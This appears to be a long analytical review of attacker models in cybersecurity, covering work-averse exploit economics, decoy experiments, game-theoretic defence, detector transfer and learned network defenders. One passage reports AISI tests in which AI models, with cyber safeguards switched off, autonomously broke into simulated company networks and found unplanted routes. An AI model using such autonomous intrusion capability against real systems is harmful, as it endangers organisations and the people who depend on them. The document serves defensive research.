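*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) proposes a mass attacker who avoids unnecessary effort. Such an attacker has a reason to stay with an old exploit, which takes very little work to maintain, rather than spend the skill and time needed to write a reliable one for a new flaw. Much security advice instead assumes that attackers will eventually use any serious flaw they can exploit.

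In their model, N machines are potential targets, and the attacker's current exploits work on a share θ of them. Owners install patches at rate λ, so after time t the attacker can still reach Nθe<sup>−λt</sup> machines. A new exploit has a fixed cost C and raises the share of vulnerable machines from θ to θ′. With r for the revenue per machine and δ for the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, the attacker adds the new exploit at time

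T\* = (1/δ) ln( C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) (θ′ − θ)N ),

as long as the quantity inside the logarithm is at least 1.

Suppose the new exploit costs as much as 1,000 machines bring in, it works on 1,000 new machines, and δ and λ are both 1% per day. The quantity inside the logarithm is then 1,000 − 500 = 500, and the attacker waits 621 days. If the cost falls by a quarter, the wait shortens only to 552 days. If the cost falls by half, the attacker no longer has any reason to wait.

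This formula does not follow from profit maximisation alone. In the simplified model, the old and new exploits earn money independently, so an attacker who only maximised profit would build the new exploit immediately if it could ever pay for itself, and otherwise never. The long but finite wait comes from an added condition, which compares the benefit of further delay with the revenue from a single machine. The general predictions, such as longer waits for more expensive exploits, are therefore more credible than any exact date.

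Allodi and colleagues draw five predictions from the model:

- Attackers will use only one reliable exploit per software version, because a second one would reach the same machines.
- They will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit.
- It will usually take more than 100 days before a new exploit is worth more than the old one.
- Attackers will wait longer if the old exploit still reaches many machines, and less long if the new one reaches many others.
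- An exploit that gives more control over each machine will earn more per machine, so attackers will need fewer victims.

### What two million records show

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions with Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. They arranged the records into about 2.3 million rows. Each row lists the flaws involved in two successive attacks on similar machines, the time between the attacks and the number of machines that received both.

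The attackers were slow to switch to new flaws. Until about 800 days after the first attack, the next attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

For every type of software, the most common pair of attacks was two on the same flaw. The model predicts that attackers who change flaws will usually move to another version of the software, since a second exploit for the same version gains them nothing. Attacks on browser plug-ins followed this pattern. Office-type software had no such changes, so the prediction could not be tested there. For servers, moves to another version and moves to another flaw in the same version were almost equally common. Sometimes the latter were more common, though by no more than chance could explain. Allodi and colleagues had expected a narrower gap for servers, because attackers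 may need several exploits to get past servers' stronger protection.

Internet Explorer contradicted the prediction because of one pair of flaws in version 7. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed. Removing this pair restored the predicted order. Removing an exception after seeing the result weakens the evidence, but the researchers' explanation fits the model, since the second exploit would have taken almost no effort to write.

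They also ran regressions to estimate how each factor affected the number of machines attacked. The table shows the results with all four factors included, controlling for country, type of user and how often the user was attacked.

| Factor | Predicted effect on machines attacked | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra year between the two attacks | Fewer | 9% fewer |
| New flaw is easy to exploit | Fewer | 37% fewer |
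| New flaw has a high impact | More | 27% more |
| New flaw has a higher impact than the old one | Fewer | 19% fewer |

All four effects go in the predicted direction with the controls. Without them, the effect of time reverses in the simplest version of the regression, and the effect of a higher impact reverses in one version of the full regression. The full regression explains 13% of the variation with the controls and less than 2% without them. With this many rows, even very small effects are statistically significant.

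The pace may also be slow because only a few people can write reliable exploits, or because attackers struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. Allodi and colleagues doubt the first explanation because many sellers compete in underground markets. The researchers could not link attacks to individual attackers, and their records include only attacks that Symantec recognised.

The study is strong evidence that mass attackers don't use every weakness, and reasonable evidence that effort affects what they do. It doesn't show that they optimise, because an attacker who kept using any exploit that still worked well enough would produce much the same records. The model also excludes targeted attackers, who may build an exploit for a single victim.

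### When attacks become cheap

Allodi and colleagues extracted their data in July 2013, and attackers still concentrated on a small share of flaws years later. The sensors behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System recorded attempts to exploit only 6.4% of published flaws. But the model's explanation for this concentration depends on exploits being expensive. Allodi and colleagues treat the all-powerful attacker as the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing, and AI is lowering that cost.

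The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

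AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The tests show how cheap a skilled attack can be, but the testers chose the target, so the results don't show what attackers would choose. They also provide little evidence about deterrence. In an earlier report, AISI noted that its test networks had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts, so the tests gave models no incentive to hold back.

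Reports of real attacks are closer to what the work-averse model predicts. In November 2026, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that it attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap AI models. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so these attackers seem to be using AI to make familiar attacks cheaper.

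Earlier that month, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The security firm VulnCheck likewise found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. That is reassuring for anyone worried that attackers will exploit every available flaw, but the same share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws.

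The share is also a poor test of whether cheaper exploits are changing attackers' behaviour. A second exploit for the same software version reaches no new machines, however cheap it is, so most flaws could remain unused even if attackers switched much faster between the useful ones. Repeating the 2013 analysis on records from 2026 would be a better test. Attackers did use both Internet Explorer flaws when the second exploit was nearly free, which is a small hint of what the new analysis might show.

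According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A modeller could therefore change the payoff function by lowering the attacker's cost of effort while keeping the value of a successful attack the same. This can change the recommended defence a lot. In FlipIt, halving the attacker's cost per move doubles how often the defender must clean a machine to make attacks unprofitable.

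### Professionals facing decoys

Targeted attackers leave too few records for this kind of analysis, so researchers recruit security professionals to act as attackers. In the Tularosa Study, 139 of them spent a day attacking copies of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For some participants, the network also had 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 participants.

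| Group | People | Average successful exploits reported | Average detected attempts on real machines with one common exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys slowed people down, even those who had been warned. Of the commands that named a machine's address, 52% included a decoy's. Half the machines were decoys, so this is about what random choice would produce. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. These results support the assumption in many honeypot games that an attacker can't tell decoys from real machines.

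The participants reacted to the warning less as the games predict. In Durkota and colleagues' model of a Swedish television network, a calculating attacker avoids a machine that looks too good to be true. In the Tularosa Study, warned participants set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were hunting for the deception, and one admitted to wasting a lot of time on it. But touching a decoy had no consequences in this experiment, whereas it ends the attack in Durkota's game, so looking for the decoys first may have been sensible.

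It is also hard to tell poor reasoning from reasonable but mistaken beliefs. Participants who faced decoys without a warning received almost three times as many failure messages from the common exploit as any other group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues see this as consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes.

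But suppose an exploit fails half the time on a real machine and always fails on a decoy. After three failures, an attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the machine was a decoy should raise that to only 7.5%, while one who started at 50% should raise it to 89%. Only the first attacker has good reason to keep trying, even though both reason perfectly.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues inferred this and other biases from behaviour rather than measuring them directly. Telling participants about deception when there were no decoys had no statistically significant effect, though some blamed decoys that did not exist. More than half of the participants said such work normally takes them a week or longer. Nobody was defending the network or threatening them with arrest.

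Participants also decided for themselves what counted as valuable information. This made the task more realistic, but nobody can say whether they made the best choices without knowing their payoffs. Researchers avoid this problem in laboratory tasks such as the insider attack game by telling players what each target is worth.

### A game beside a capture-the-flag contest

Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, compared a game directly with human attackers. In 18 sessions, people with hacking skills tried to steal a "flag", a piece of secret text, from each of three vulnerable programs. A program had either no defence, a filter for known attack code, or a honey-patch. A honey-patch fixes the flaw but makes it look as if it is still there, and sends anyone who tries to exploit it to a decoy copy with a fake flag.

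Participants captured the real flag in 13 of 17 attempts against undefended programs, 11 of 16 against the filter, and none of 18 against a honey-patch. In 12 of those 18, they took the fake flag, and none of them realised it was fake until the researchers told them.

In the matching zero-sum game, the attacker chooses which program to attack or does nothing. The participants had no such choice and all attacked the programs in the same order, so the experiment cannot show whether people choose targets as the game predicts.

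Bhambri and colleagues tested the numbers that an expert had put into the game. The expert assumed that a honey-patch would trap an attacker 40% of the time on every program. In the sessions, honey-patches trapped all six people who attacked the easiest program and about half of those who attacked the other two. When the researchers replaced the expert's figures with probabilities from the sessions, the defender's expected payoff fell slightly in the early stages of the game. In this case, the expert's errors affected the recommended defence less than they affected the forecast payoff. When future payoffs counted almost as much as immediate ones, the recommended probability of starting by honey-patching the easiest program rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

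### Trying to provoke mistakes

Some recent experiments are designed to make attackers choose badly. The GAMBiT project, which Beltz and colleagues describe, ran three rounds with 61 skilled participants, who spent two days attacking a simulated company network of 38 machines. Two of the rounds included "triggers" meant to provoke particular biases. One was a note, apparently from an earlier attacker, listing login details that offered a fast but risky shortcut. The note was meant to exploit loss aversion, which may lead people to take risks to avoid losing progress.

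Participants in the round without triggers got further into the network, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495). They also directed 68% of their commands at the 13 machines on the real route, compared with 50% in the later round with triggers. In all three rounds, most participants never got past the second of 12 stages, which left little room to measure progress. Several triggers had no clear effect on the behaviour they were supposed to change. For example, mislabelled administrator accounts did not make participants use such accounts significantly more.

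Even the successful triggers don't prove that the participants were biased. False login details would also mislead a perfect reasoner who couldn't tell they were false. To isolate the bias, researchers would have to give two groups equally misleading information and present it in a tempting way to only one of them.

Kim and colleagues analyzed 33 of these participants and found no significant effect of the triggers on the attackers' recorded actions (p = 0.189). They take this as evidence that the triggers did not change which techniques people used. However, their model tests only whether the triggers changed the total amount of activity, so it could have missed a change in the mix of techniques.

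Modellers can also include biases in a game. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) models attackers who plan rationally but may misread new evidence during the attack, for instance by ignoring signs that their plan is failing. In simulations, well-timed deception improved the defender's total payoff by at least 40%. This result depends on the assumed biases, so it shows what a defender could gain if real attackers have them. The experiments described above all used people, and defences that depend on human frustration or tiredness may be less useful against AI agents.

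### Equilibrium as a safeguard

Defenders of game theory can reply that a strategy doesn't have to predict the attacker in order to protect against them. The argument is strongest for zero-sum games. The defender in Bhambri and colleagues' game chooses the mixed strategy with the best worst-case value:

V(s) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> π(d) Q(s, d, a),

where π(d) is the probability of defence d, and Q is the defender's expected total payoff if the attacker takes action a in state s.

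If only the immediate payoffs count, the defender gets 2.9 for honey-patching the program that the attacker chooses and −8.9 for honey-patching the wrong one. The best worst-case strategy is to honey-patch each program a third of the time, which gives an expected payoff of (2.9 − 8.9 − 8.9)/3, or about −5, whichever program the attacker chooses. If the attacker does nothing, the defender loses only 3. The defender's expected payoff therefore can't fall below about −5, whatever the attacker's biases, mistakes or motives.

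A defender who relies on this guarantee can't benefit from knowing the attacker's habits. Everyone in the experiment started with the easiest program, so a defender who knew this could have honey-patched it every time for a payoff of 2.9. But if the attackers changed their habits, the same defence would have a payoff of −8.9.

Many equilibrium strategies lack such a guarantee. In the alarm game, which is not zero-sum, if the attacker attacks every time, a defender playing the Stackelberg strategy does worse than one who always raises the alarm, even though the attacker gains nothing on average by attacking. A defender who wants a safeguard should therefore use the maximin strategy and treat other equilibrium strategies as forecasts that could be wrong.

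Even a maximin strategy protects only against the attacks included in the game. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the Zero Energy network had been through threat modelling, a systematic search for likely attacks, and a review of its security design. The AI models still found routes into the network that AISI had not planted. A defender who had solved a game containing only the attacks the designers listed would have had no guarantee against routes they had missed.

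## Whether learned models hold when networks, defences or attackers change

A game-theoretic model covers only the attacks its designers included. A learned model has a similar limit, because it is trained on records from particular networks, with particular defences, at a particular time. A company that uses the model will have a network that differs from those in some way, and it will probably change its defences in response to the model's predictions.

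### A new network

The clearest tests of transfer, meaning how well a model works on data it was not fitted to, come from intrusion detectors, which are programs that label each network connection as normal or as part of an attack. Researchers fit detectors to records in the same way as models that forecast an intruder's choices, and can easily run them on a second network. But detectors model what attacks look like rather than what an intruder will do next, so they are only indirect evidence about how well forecasts transfer.

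Three studies did this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) and *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) used traffic from test networks that imitate ordinary organisations. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) used networks of sensors, controllers and other connected devices. The table gives F1 scores, where a perfect detector scores 1.

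| Study | Detector | F1 on the home network | F1 on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos | Random forest | 0.997 | 0.78 |
| Atif and Ali | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.03 to 0.81, depending on the inputs |
| Hakim and colleagues, first target | Four small models | 0.97 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Hakim and colleagues, second target | The same four | 0.97 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that its best model was less than 40% accurate when trained on either of two traffic datasets and tested on the other. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it was 95% accurate on one and 99.8% on the other.

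Part of the gap arises because scores on a model's home dataset are too high. A single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical connections, and a random split puts some of them in the training data and the rest in the test data. When Campos held out whole attacks instead, the best F1 score on the same dataset fell from 0.997 to 0.596. On a corrected version of the dataset, the score was 0.949, so faulty records seem to explain much of that fall.

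Measured against these stricter same-network scores, the drop from moving to another network looks smaller. The random forest trained on the 2017 collection scored 0.78 on the 2018 one, while a random forest trained on the 2018 collection itself scored 0.77 on attacks it had not seen. When models were trained on the 2018 collection and tested on the 2017 one, the random forest's score fell a little and that of a different model, XGBoost, fell by more than half. This was a fairly easy test, because the two collections contain similar attacks made with largely the same tools.

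Atif and Ali show how a detector can do well on the network it was trained on for the wrong reason. Every internet packet carries a counter called time to live, whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. In their training data, the normal traffic and the attacks came from different machines, so a detector could learn to recognise the machine instead of the attack. With this counter removed from the inputs, the detector still scored only 0.05 on the second network. Removing packet lengths as well reduced the score to 0.03, but removing three more inputs raised it to 0.81.

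The score on the home network stayed at about 0.997 throughout, so a defender could not have used it to tell which version would transfer. Atif and Ali chose the final set of inputs by checking scores on the second network. A company without labelled attacks from its own network could not do that, so 0.81 is optimistic.

RoBERTa, a small language model that reads each connection as text, matched XGBoost on the network it was trained on. On the second network, it flagged 78% of normal connections as attacks. Its F1 score there was about 0.66, 15 points below XGBoost's. Half of the test connections were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.67.

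To stop their detectors from memorising port numbers, a well-known shortcut, Hakim and colleagues sorted ports into four broad categories. The detectors then relied on the categories instead. The most important category for their decision tree, "no destination port", appeared in 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network, but in only 0.42% and 0.09% on the other two networks.

On the second of those networks, 7.3% of the traffic was malicious. Flagging every connection would have given an F1 score of 0.14, slightly better than any of the four detectors. The test was harsh because the models could use only 16 simple inputs, and this network's data lacked four of them. Still, the same 16 inputs had been enough for an F1 score of 0.97 on the network where the models were trained.

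### Changes over time

A model can also fail on the network whose data it was trained on, because attackers and ordinary users change their behaviour, a change researchers call drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, and notes that malware classifiers trained on old samples get worse quickly. It cites TESSERACT, a testing framework that requires training data to be older than test data, because ignoring dates had inflated many published results.

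In an experiment by Bui, Boffa and colleagues, summarised by Atif and Ali, a language model labelled attacks correctly 98% of the time on a random split, but only 79% of the time when the test data came from a later period with new attacks. Drift can also raise accuracy, as it did for the Tiresias alert predictor, which improved without retraining when the mix of alerts changed. A company watching only the accuracy of such a model could miss that its attackers were doing something new.

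### A new attacker

A program that defends a network can contain a model of the attacker even if nobody wrote one down. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that lead to higher total payoffs. If attacker k appears in a share μ<sub>k</sub> of the training runs, the program is looking for the strategy π that maximises

Σ<sub>k</sub> μ<sub>k</sub> E[total payoff | π, attacker k].

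The choice of training attackers, and of how often each appears, therefore works as a forecast of whom the defender will meet.

The best-known tests of such defenders are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, in which programs defended a small simulated company network. The defender can only lose points, so a perfect score is 0. At each step, it loses 0.1 for every ordinary machine the attacker fully controls (apart from the one where the attack starts) and 1 for every server. It also loses 1 whenever it wipes and restores a machine, and 10 whenever the attacker disrupts the main operational server.

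The attackers follow fixed scripts. B-line starts with the network's layout and heads straight for the operational server. Meander has to explore, and takes over each part of the network before moving on. A third attacker does nothing, which tests whether the defender overreacts to false alarms.

The winners of the first challenge trained one strategy against B-line and another against Meander, then trained a controller to choose between the two at every step. Foley, Highnam and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, give the average totals:

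| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller choosing between them | −11.01 | −5.84 |

Each specialist did badly against the attacker it had not trained on. The controller avoided this problem and did about as well as a controller that was told which attacker it faced. Kiely and colleagues report that controllers of this type were also the most effective approach in the second challenge. However, the controller can only pick from strategies for attackers on its list, so it has the same weakness as a Bayesian game whose list of attacker types leaves out the real one.

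*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) tested defenders against an unfamiliar attacker, a version of Meander that could attack machines it had already broken into. This wastes some of the attacker's turns, and three simple defenders, including one that just restores any machine with an alert, lost 11% to 24% less than before. Five of the six learned defenders did 11% to 65% worse. One likely reason is that the new attacker came back for machines it had lost, which none of the defenders had seen in training.

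The learned defenders still scored much better in absolute terms. The team's best entry fell from −19 to −27, while the simple restoring rule scored −175 even against the weaker attacker. Of those two, the learned defender is the better choice, despite its larger percentage drop.

Changes to the network hurt performance more. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the operating systems of two servers, their best entry's losses tripled, from 57 to 172. The program received a fixed list of yes-or-no facts about each machine, so it had learned rules for particular machines, including which decoys to put on them. Adding new routes between machines raised its losses by only 25%. Wolk and colleagues think a mismatch in routes is more realistic than one in operating systems, because defenders usually know what their own servers run.

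The fourth CAGE challenge has a larger network and a team of defending programs. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) audits the challenge's two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, by running them against the usual attacker and a new one designed by hand. The new attacker breaks into machines faster, returns to those it already controls and spends more time on damage. KEEP's score fell from −187 against the usual attacker to −1,116 against the new one, and H-MARL's fell from −136 to −843.

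This sixfold loss mixes two effects, since the new attacker is both unfamiliar and more destructive. Nobody trained a defender against it for comparison. Rice and colleagues added a simple supervisor that could see the network's true state and order machines to be restored. When it waited for each program to finish its current task, it recovered 67% of KEEP's extra loss and 59% of H-MARL's. Much of the extra loss was avoidable, but only with information the two defenders did not have.

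The audit also gives reasons to distrust small differences between CAGE 4 scores:

- The simulator charges one point for every order to restore a machine, even if it discards the order because the program is busy. These charges make up 41% of KEEP's losses and 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders.
- Under the usual attacker, about 89% of the variation between KEEP's runs comes from its own random choices. The average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 6 points, but only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the competition.
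- When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times, the results ranged from −190 to −317.

This could easily reorder a ranking but could not produce a sixfold change. All of these results come from simulators. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

Training against a wider range of attackers should help. The policy-space response oracle loop replaces the fixed list of attackers with ones that adapt to the defence, but they still pursue the payoffs the modeller gave them.

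### A changed defence

A defender can also make a forecast wrong by acting on it. A company in the alarm game that has recorded attacks on 10% of days expects an average payoff of −0.5 with the alarm off and −1 with it always on, so it switches the alarm off. If the attacker notices and starts attacking every day, the company's payoff is −5 instead of the forecast −0.5.

The 10% was an accurate measurement of how often attackers struck under the old alarm rate. The mistake was to assume that it would stay the same under a new one. If q(p) is the share of days with an attack when the company raises the alarm with probability p, the company's average payoff is

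−p − 5(1 − p)q(p).

The records show q only at the alarm rate the company was using, but the decision to switch off the alarm depends on q(0). Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. People's past behaviour under one policy may be a poor guide to what they will do under another. More records from the same period would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not help estimate q(0).

Past records can be reliable if attackers don't monitor the defender. A criminal who sends a million phishing emails will not notice that one company has changed its alarm rate, so q(p) is practically constant for that criminal. The 10% forecast would then be right, and switching off the alarm would be correct.

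Most companies probably face both kinds of attacker. Suppose mass attackers strike on 10% of days whatever the company does, and on a further share s of days a targeted attacker is watching for an opportunity. If the company has been raising the alarm 5/6 of the time, the targeted attacker has stayed away, so the records show attacks on 10% of days, whatever s is. Keeping the alarm rate at 5/6 has an average payoff of about −0.92. Switching the alarm off has an average payoff of −5(0.1 + s), which is better only if s is below about 8%. The company cannot tell from its records whether s is that low.

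Pooling records from many companies does not remove this problem if they all had similar defences. Pooling can also create a version of the problem for mass attackers. One company's decision doesn't affect these attackers, but thousands of companies following the same forecast can make an attack unprofitable. DoublePulsar alerts fell sharply in the Tiresias data, probably because of patching. A forecast based on the earlier weeks would have been wrong partly for that reason.

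### Attackers who mislead the learner

A more ambitious attacker could try to control what the defender learns. Several algorithms learn a good Stackelberg strategy by varying the defence and observing which target the attacker chooses. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show how poor the learned strategy can be if the attacker chooses targets to mislead the defender.

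In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B, but nothing from a guarded target. A defender who knew these values would guard A three quarters of the time. The attacker would still choose A, for an average gain of 0.75, and the defender would lose 0.25 on average. But if the attacker always acts as if A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker then attacks A for an average gain of 1.5, and the defender's average loss doubles to 0.5.

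An even split is the defender's maximin strategy here, which the defender could have worked out without observing anyone. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games where the attacker picks one target, some optimal lie always leaves the defender playing a maximin strategy. If the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none full protection, every optimal lie has this effect, and one of them is to pretend that the game is zero-sum.

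Whatever the attacker pretends to want, the defender will only choose a strategy that seems to guarantee at least the maximin payoff. The target the attacker hits must therefore have at least as much protection as the maximin strategy would give it. The attacker wants that protection to be as low as possible, and pretending to be purely destructive reduces it to exactly this minimum.

A spy could deceive the manufacturer with the design files in the same way. If the manufacturer knows that the spy cares little about sabotage, it watches the design server about 91% of the time and loses 0.9 on average. If the spy acts as though sabotage were as attractive as theft, the manufacturer learns to split its time evenly and loses an average of 5.

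But the deception initially reduces the spy's gains. Suppose the company tries watching the design server 70% of the time. An attacker who valued both targets equally would attack the production system, so the spy must do the same to maintain the deception, gaining 0.7 instead of the 3 available from the designs. The spy gives up 2.3 in each such attack but gains an extra 4.1 in each later attack under the even split. The deception is therefore worthwhile for a spy who expects to return many times, but not for a thief who needs to copy the files only once.

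Gan and colleagues' result depends on this kind of patience. They ignore losses during the learning period because they expect the final strategy to be in use for much longer, and they assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely. The attacker must also know the defender's payoffs and realise that the defender is learning. Few intruders are likely to know so much about a company's losses, although they could easily follow a rough version of the rule "pretend to want whatever hurts the defender most".

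Their remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a response to each type of attacker it might seem to face. In the example with the guard, the defender could decide that if it learns an even split, it will guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who pretends to value the targets equally must then attack B to keep up the pretence, and gains about 0.5. It would gain 0.75 by behaving honestly, so it no longer benefits from this particular lie.

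For a known, finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm for the best such policy, under which every type does best by behaving honestly. In simulations with random attackers, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation unless the list included a purely destructive type for others to imitate. With that type on the list, the best policy sometimes gave the defender nearly the same payoff as it would have got from honest attackers. No policy can give the defender more than the maximin payoff against an attacker who really is purely destructive.

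This remedy assumes that the defender knows which types are possible and that the attacker learns the policy. It also depends on the structure of security games. In the earlier *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) considered general Stackelberg games, where the defender also has a probability for each type. In their example, a well-chosen policy raised a park ranger's average payoff against two kinds of poacher from 0 to about 0.25. But they proved that finding even a roughly optimal policy is computationally intractable in general.

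In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) removed the limit on which payoffs the attacker can pretend to have. They proved that the attacker can bring about a combination of defender strategy and attacker action if and only if it gives the defender at least the maximin payoff. The attacker can also calculate the best false payoffs quickly, but must again know the defender's payoffs and consistently act as if the false ones were real. They left countermeasures for this wider setting as an open problem.

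Their theorem implies that a deceived defender still gets the maximin payoff, which is −1 in the alarm game. Every outcome at least that good for the defender gives the attacker 0 or less. The attacker gets 0 by behaving honestly, so it gains nothing by lying. A company that simply acts on a learned attack rate has no such guarantee, which is how it ended up with −5.

The floor no longer holds if the attacker stops pretending after the defender has committed. A saboteur could imitate the spy until the manufacturer watches the design server 91% of the time, then attack the production system, giving the manufacturer an expected loss of 9.1. Gan and colleagues leave this case out of their model because the switch would alert the defender. That is a reasonable simplification for poaching or airport patrols, where attacks recur, but a saboteur may want only one successful attack.

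### Retraining, pooling and rebuilding

Supporters of learned models can reply that old models can be updated or replaced. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists ways to update a detector, including retraining it on recent data at regular intervals, adding new models to an existing group, and adjusting a neural network without retraining it from scratch.

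Hakim and colleagues tested how much a little local data helps. With 2,961 labelled examples from the first new network, one of their models improved from about 0.28 to 0.585, but it fell back to 0.429 as they added more. Their decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 examples, when it rose from 0.17 to 0.64. A third model gained very little and the fourth nothing. Retraining can therefore recover a good part of the loss, but not reliably. It also requires labelled attacks from the company's own network, and Campos points out that it helps little if the new data are as narrow as the old.

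Retraining also works poorly against an attacker who watches the defender. Suppose the company in the alarm game re-estimates the attack rate every day from the last ten days, and raises the alarm whenever the estimate exceeds 20%. An attacker who understands this rule can attack for three days, wait through eight days of alarms until the first of those attacks drops out of the window, and start again. The company then loses 23 points every 11 days, or 2.1 a day, even though its model is never more than a day old. It would lose only 1 point a day if it raised the alarm every day.

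Pooling data from many networks is a better way to handle new ones. The detectors in these tests mostly learned from a single collection of traffic, so they could rely on shortcuts that happened to work there. A model trained on thousands of networks is less able to rely on such shortcuts, and one attacker's false behaviour makes up much less of its data. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well a large pooled system would work on new networks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which combines data from many sensors, predicted later exploitation attempts well, though mostly attempts recorded by the same kinds of sensor.

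Game-theoretic models also need updating when the network changes. Honeypot placements that were optimal for one snapshot of an Active Directory network did poorly on later snapshots. Someone has to update the routes, costs and payoffs in a game whenever the real ones change, whereas a learned model can at least take in new records automatically.

A game-theoretic model has an advantage when the attacker's behaviour changes but the attacker's payoffs stay the same. The alarm rate of 5/6 does not depend on how often anyone has attacked, so the company has no reason to lower it after a quiet month. But if the attacker's gain rises from 5 to 8, that rate no longer deters attacks, and the company may find out only when attacks begin.

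## Which approach protects better, and how the two can be combined

To find out which approach protects better, researchers would have to give two groups of defenders the same resources, expose them to the same attackers and compare their losses. One group would follow the solution of a game and the other a learned model. Nobody seems to have done this on real company networks, partly because a trial would need so many companies. If 2% of companies using one approach have a serious intrusion each year and the other approach halves that rate, a one-year trial needs about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The closest available tests were done with volunteers, in simulators and in a wildlife park.

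### Warnings in the insider attack game

In the insider attack game, volunteers play an employee who wants to steal data from one of six computers. The company can monitor two of them at a time. Volunteers see what each computer is worth, the penalty for being caught and the chance that the company is monitoring it. After choosing a computer, they may get a warning, sometimes false, that the company is monitoring it. They then attack or withdraw.

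The defence comes from a Stackelberg game with signals. The company always sends a warning when it is monitoring the computer, and adds as many false warnings as it can without making an attack after a warning profitable. If x is the chance of monitoring, g the gain from an undetected attack and c the penalty, the probability w of a false warning on an unmonitored computer is

w = xc/((1 − x)g).

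If the defender monitors half the time and the payoffs are those of the alarm game (a gain of 5 and a penalty of 1), w is 1/5. The player then gets a warning 60% of the time, and five in six warnings are true, which is the probability at which the attacker in the alarm game becomes indifferent. A perfectly calculating player who withdraws when indifferent would attack only when there is no warning, which is 40% of the time. If there were never any warnings, the same player would always attack.

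Edward Cranford, Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues tested this defence on people in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021). The warnings reduced attacks compared with sending none, but by less than the theory predicted for a perfectly rational attacker. An instance-based model, which bases its choices on remembered outcomes, accurately reproduced the human decisions.

Quantal response would also predict too many attacks here. Attacking and withdrawing are worth the same after a warning, so an attacker with λ = 1 ignores half of the warnings and attacks about 70% of the time instead of 40%.

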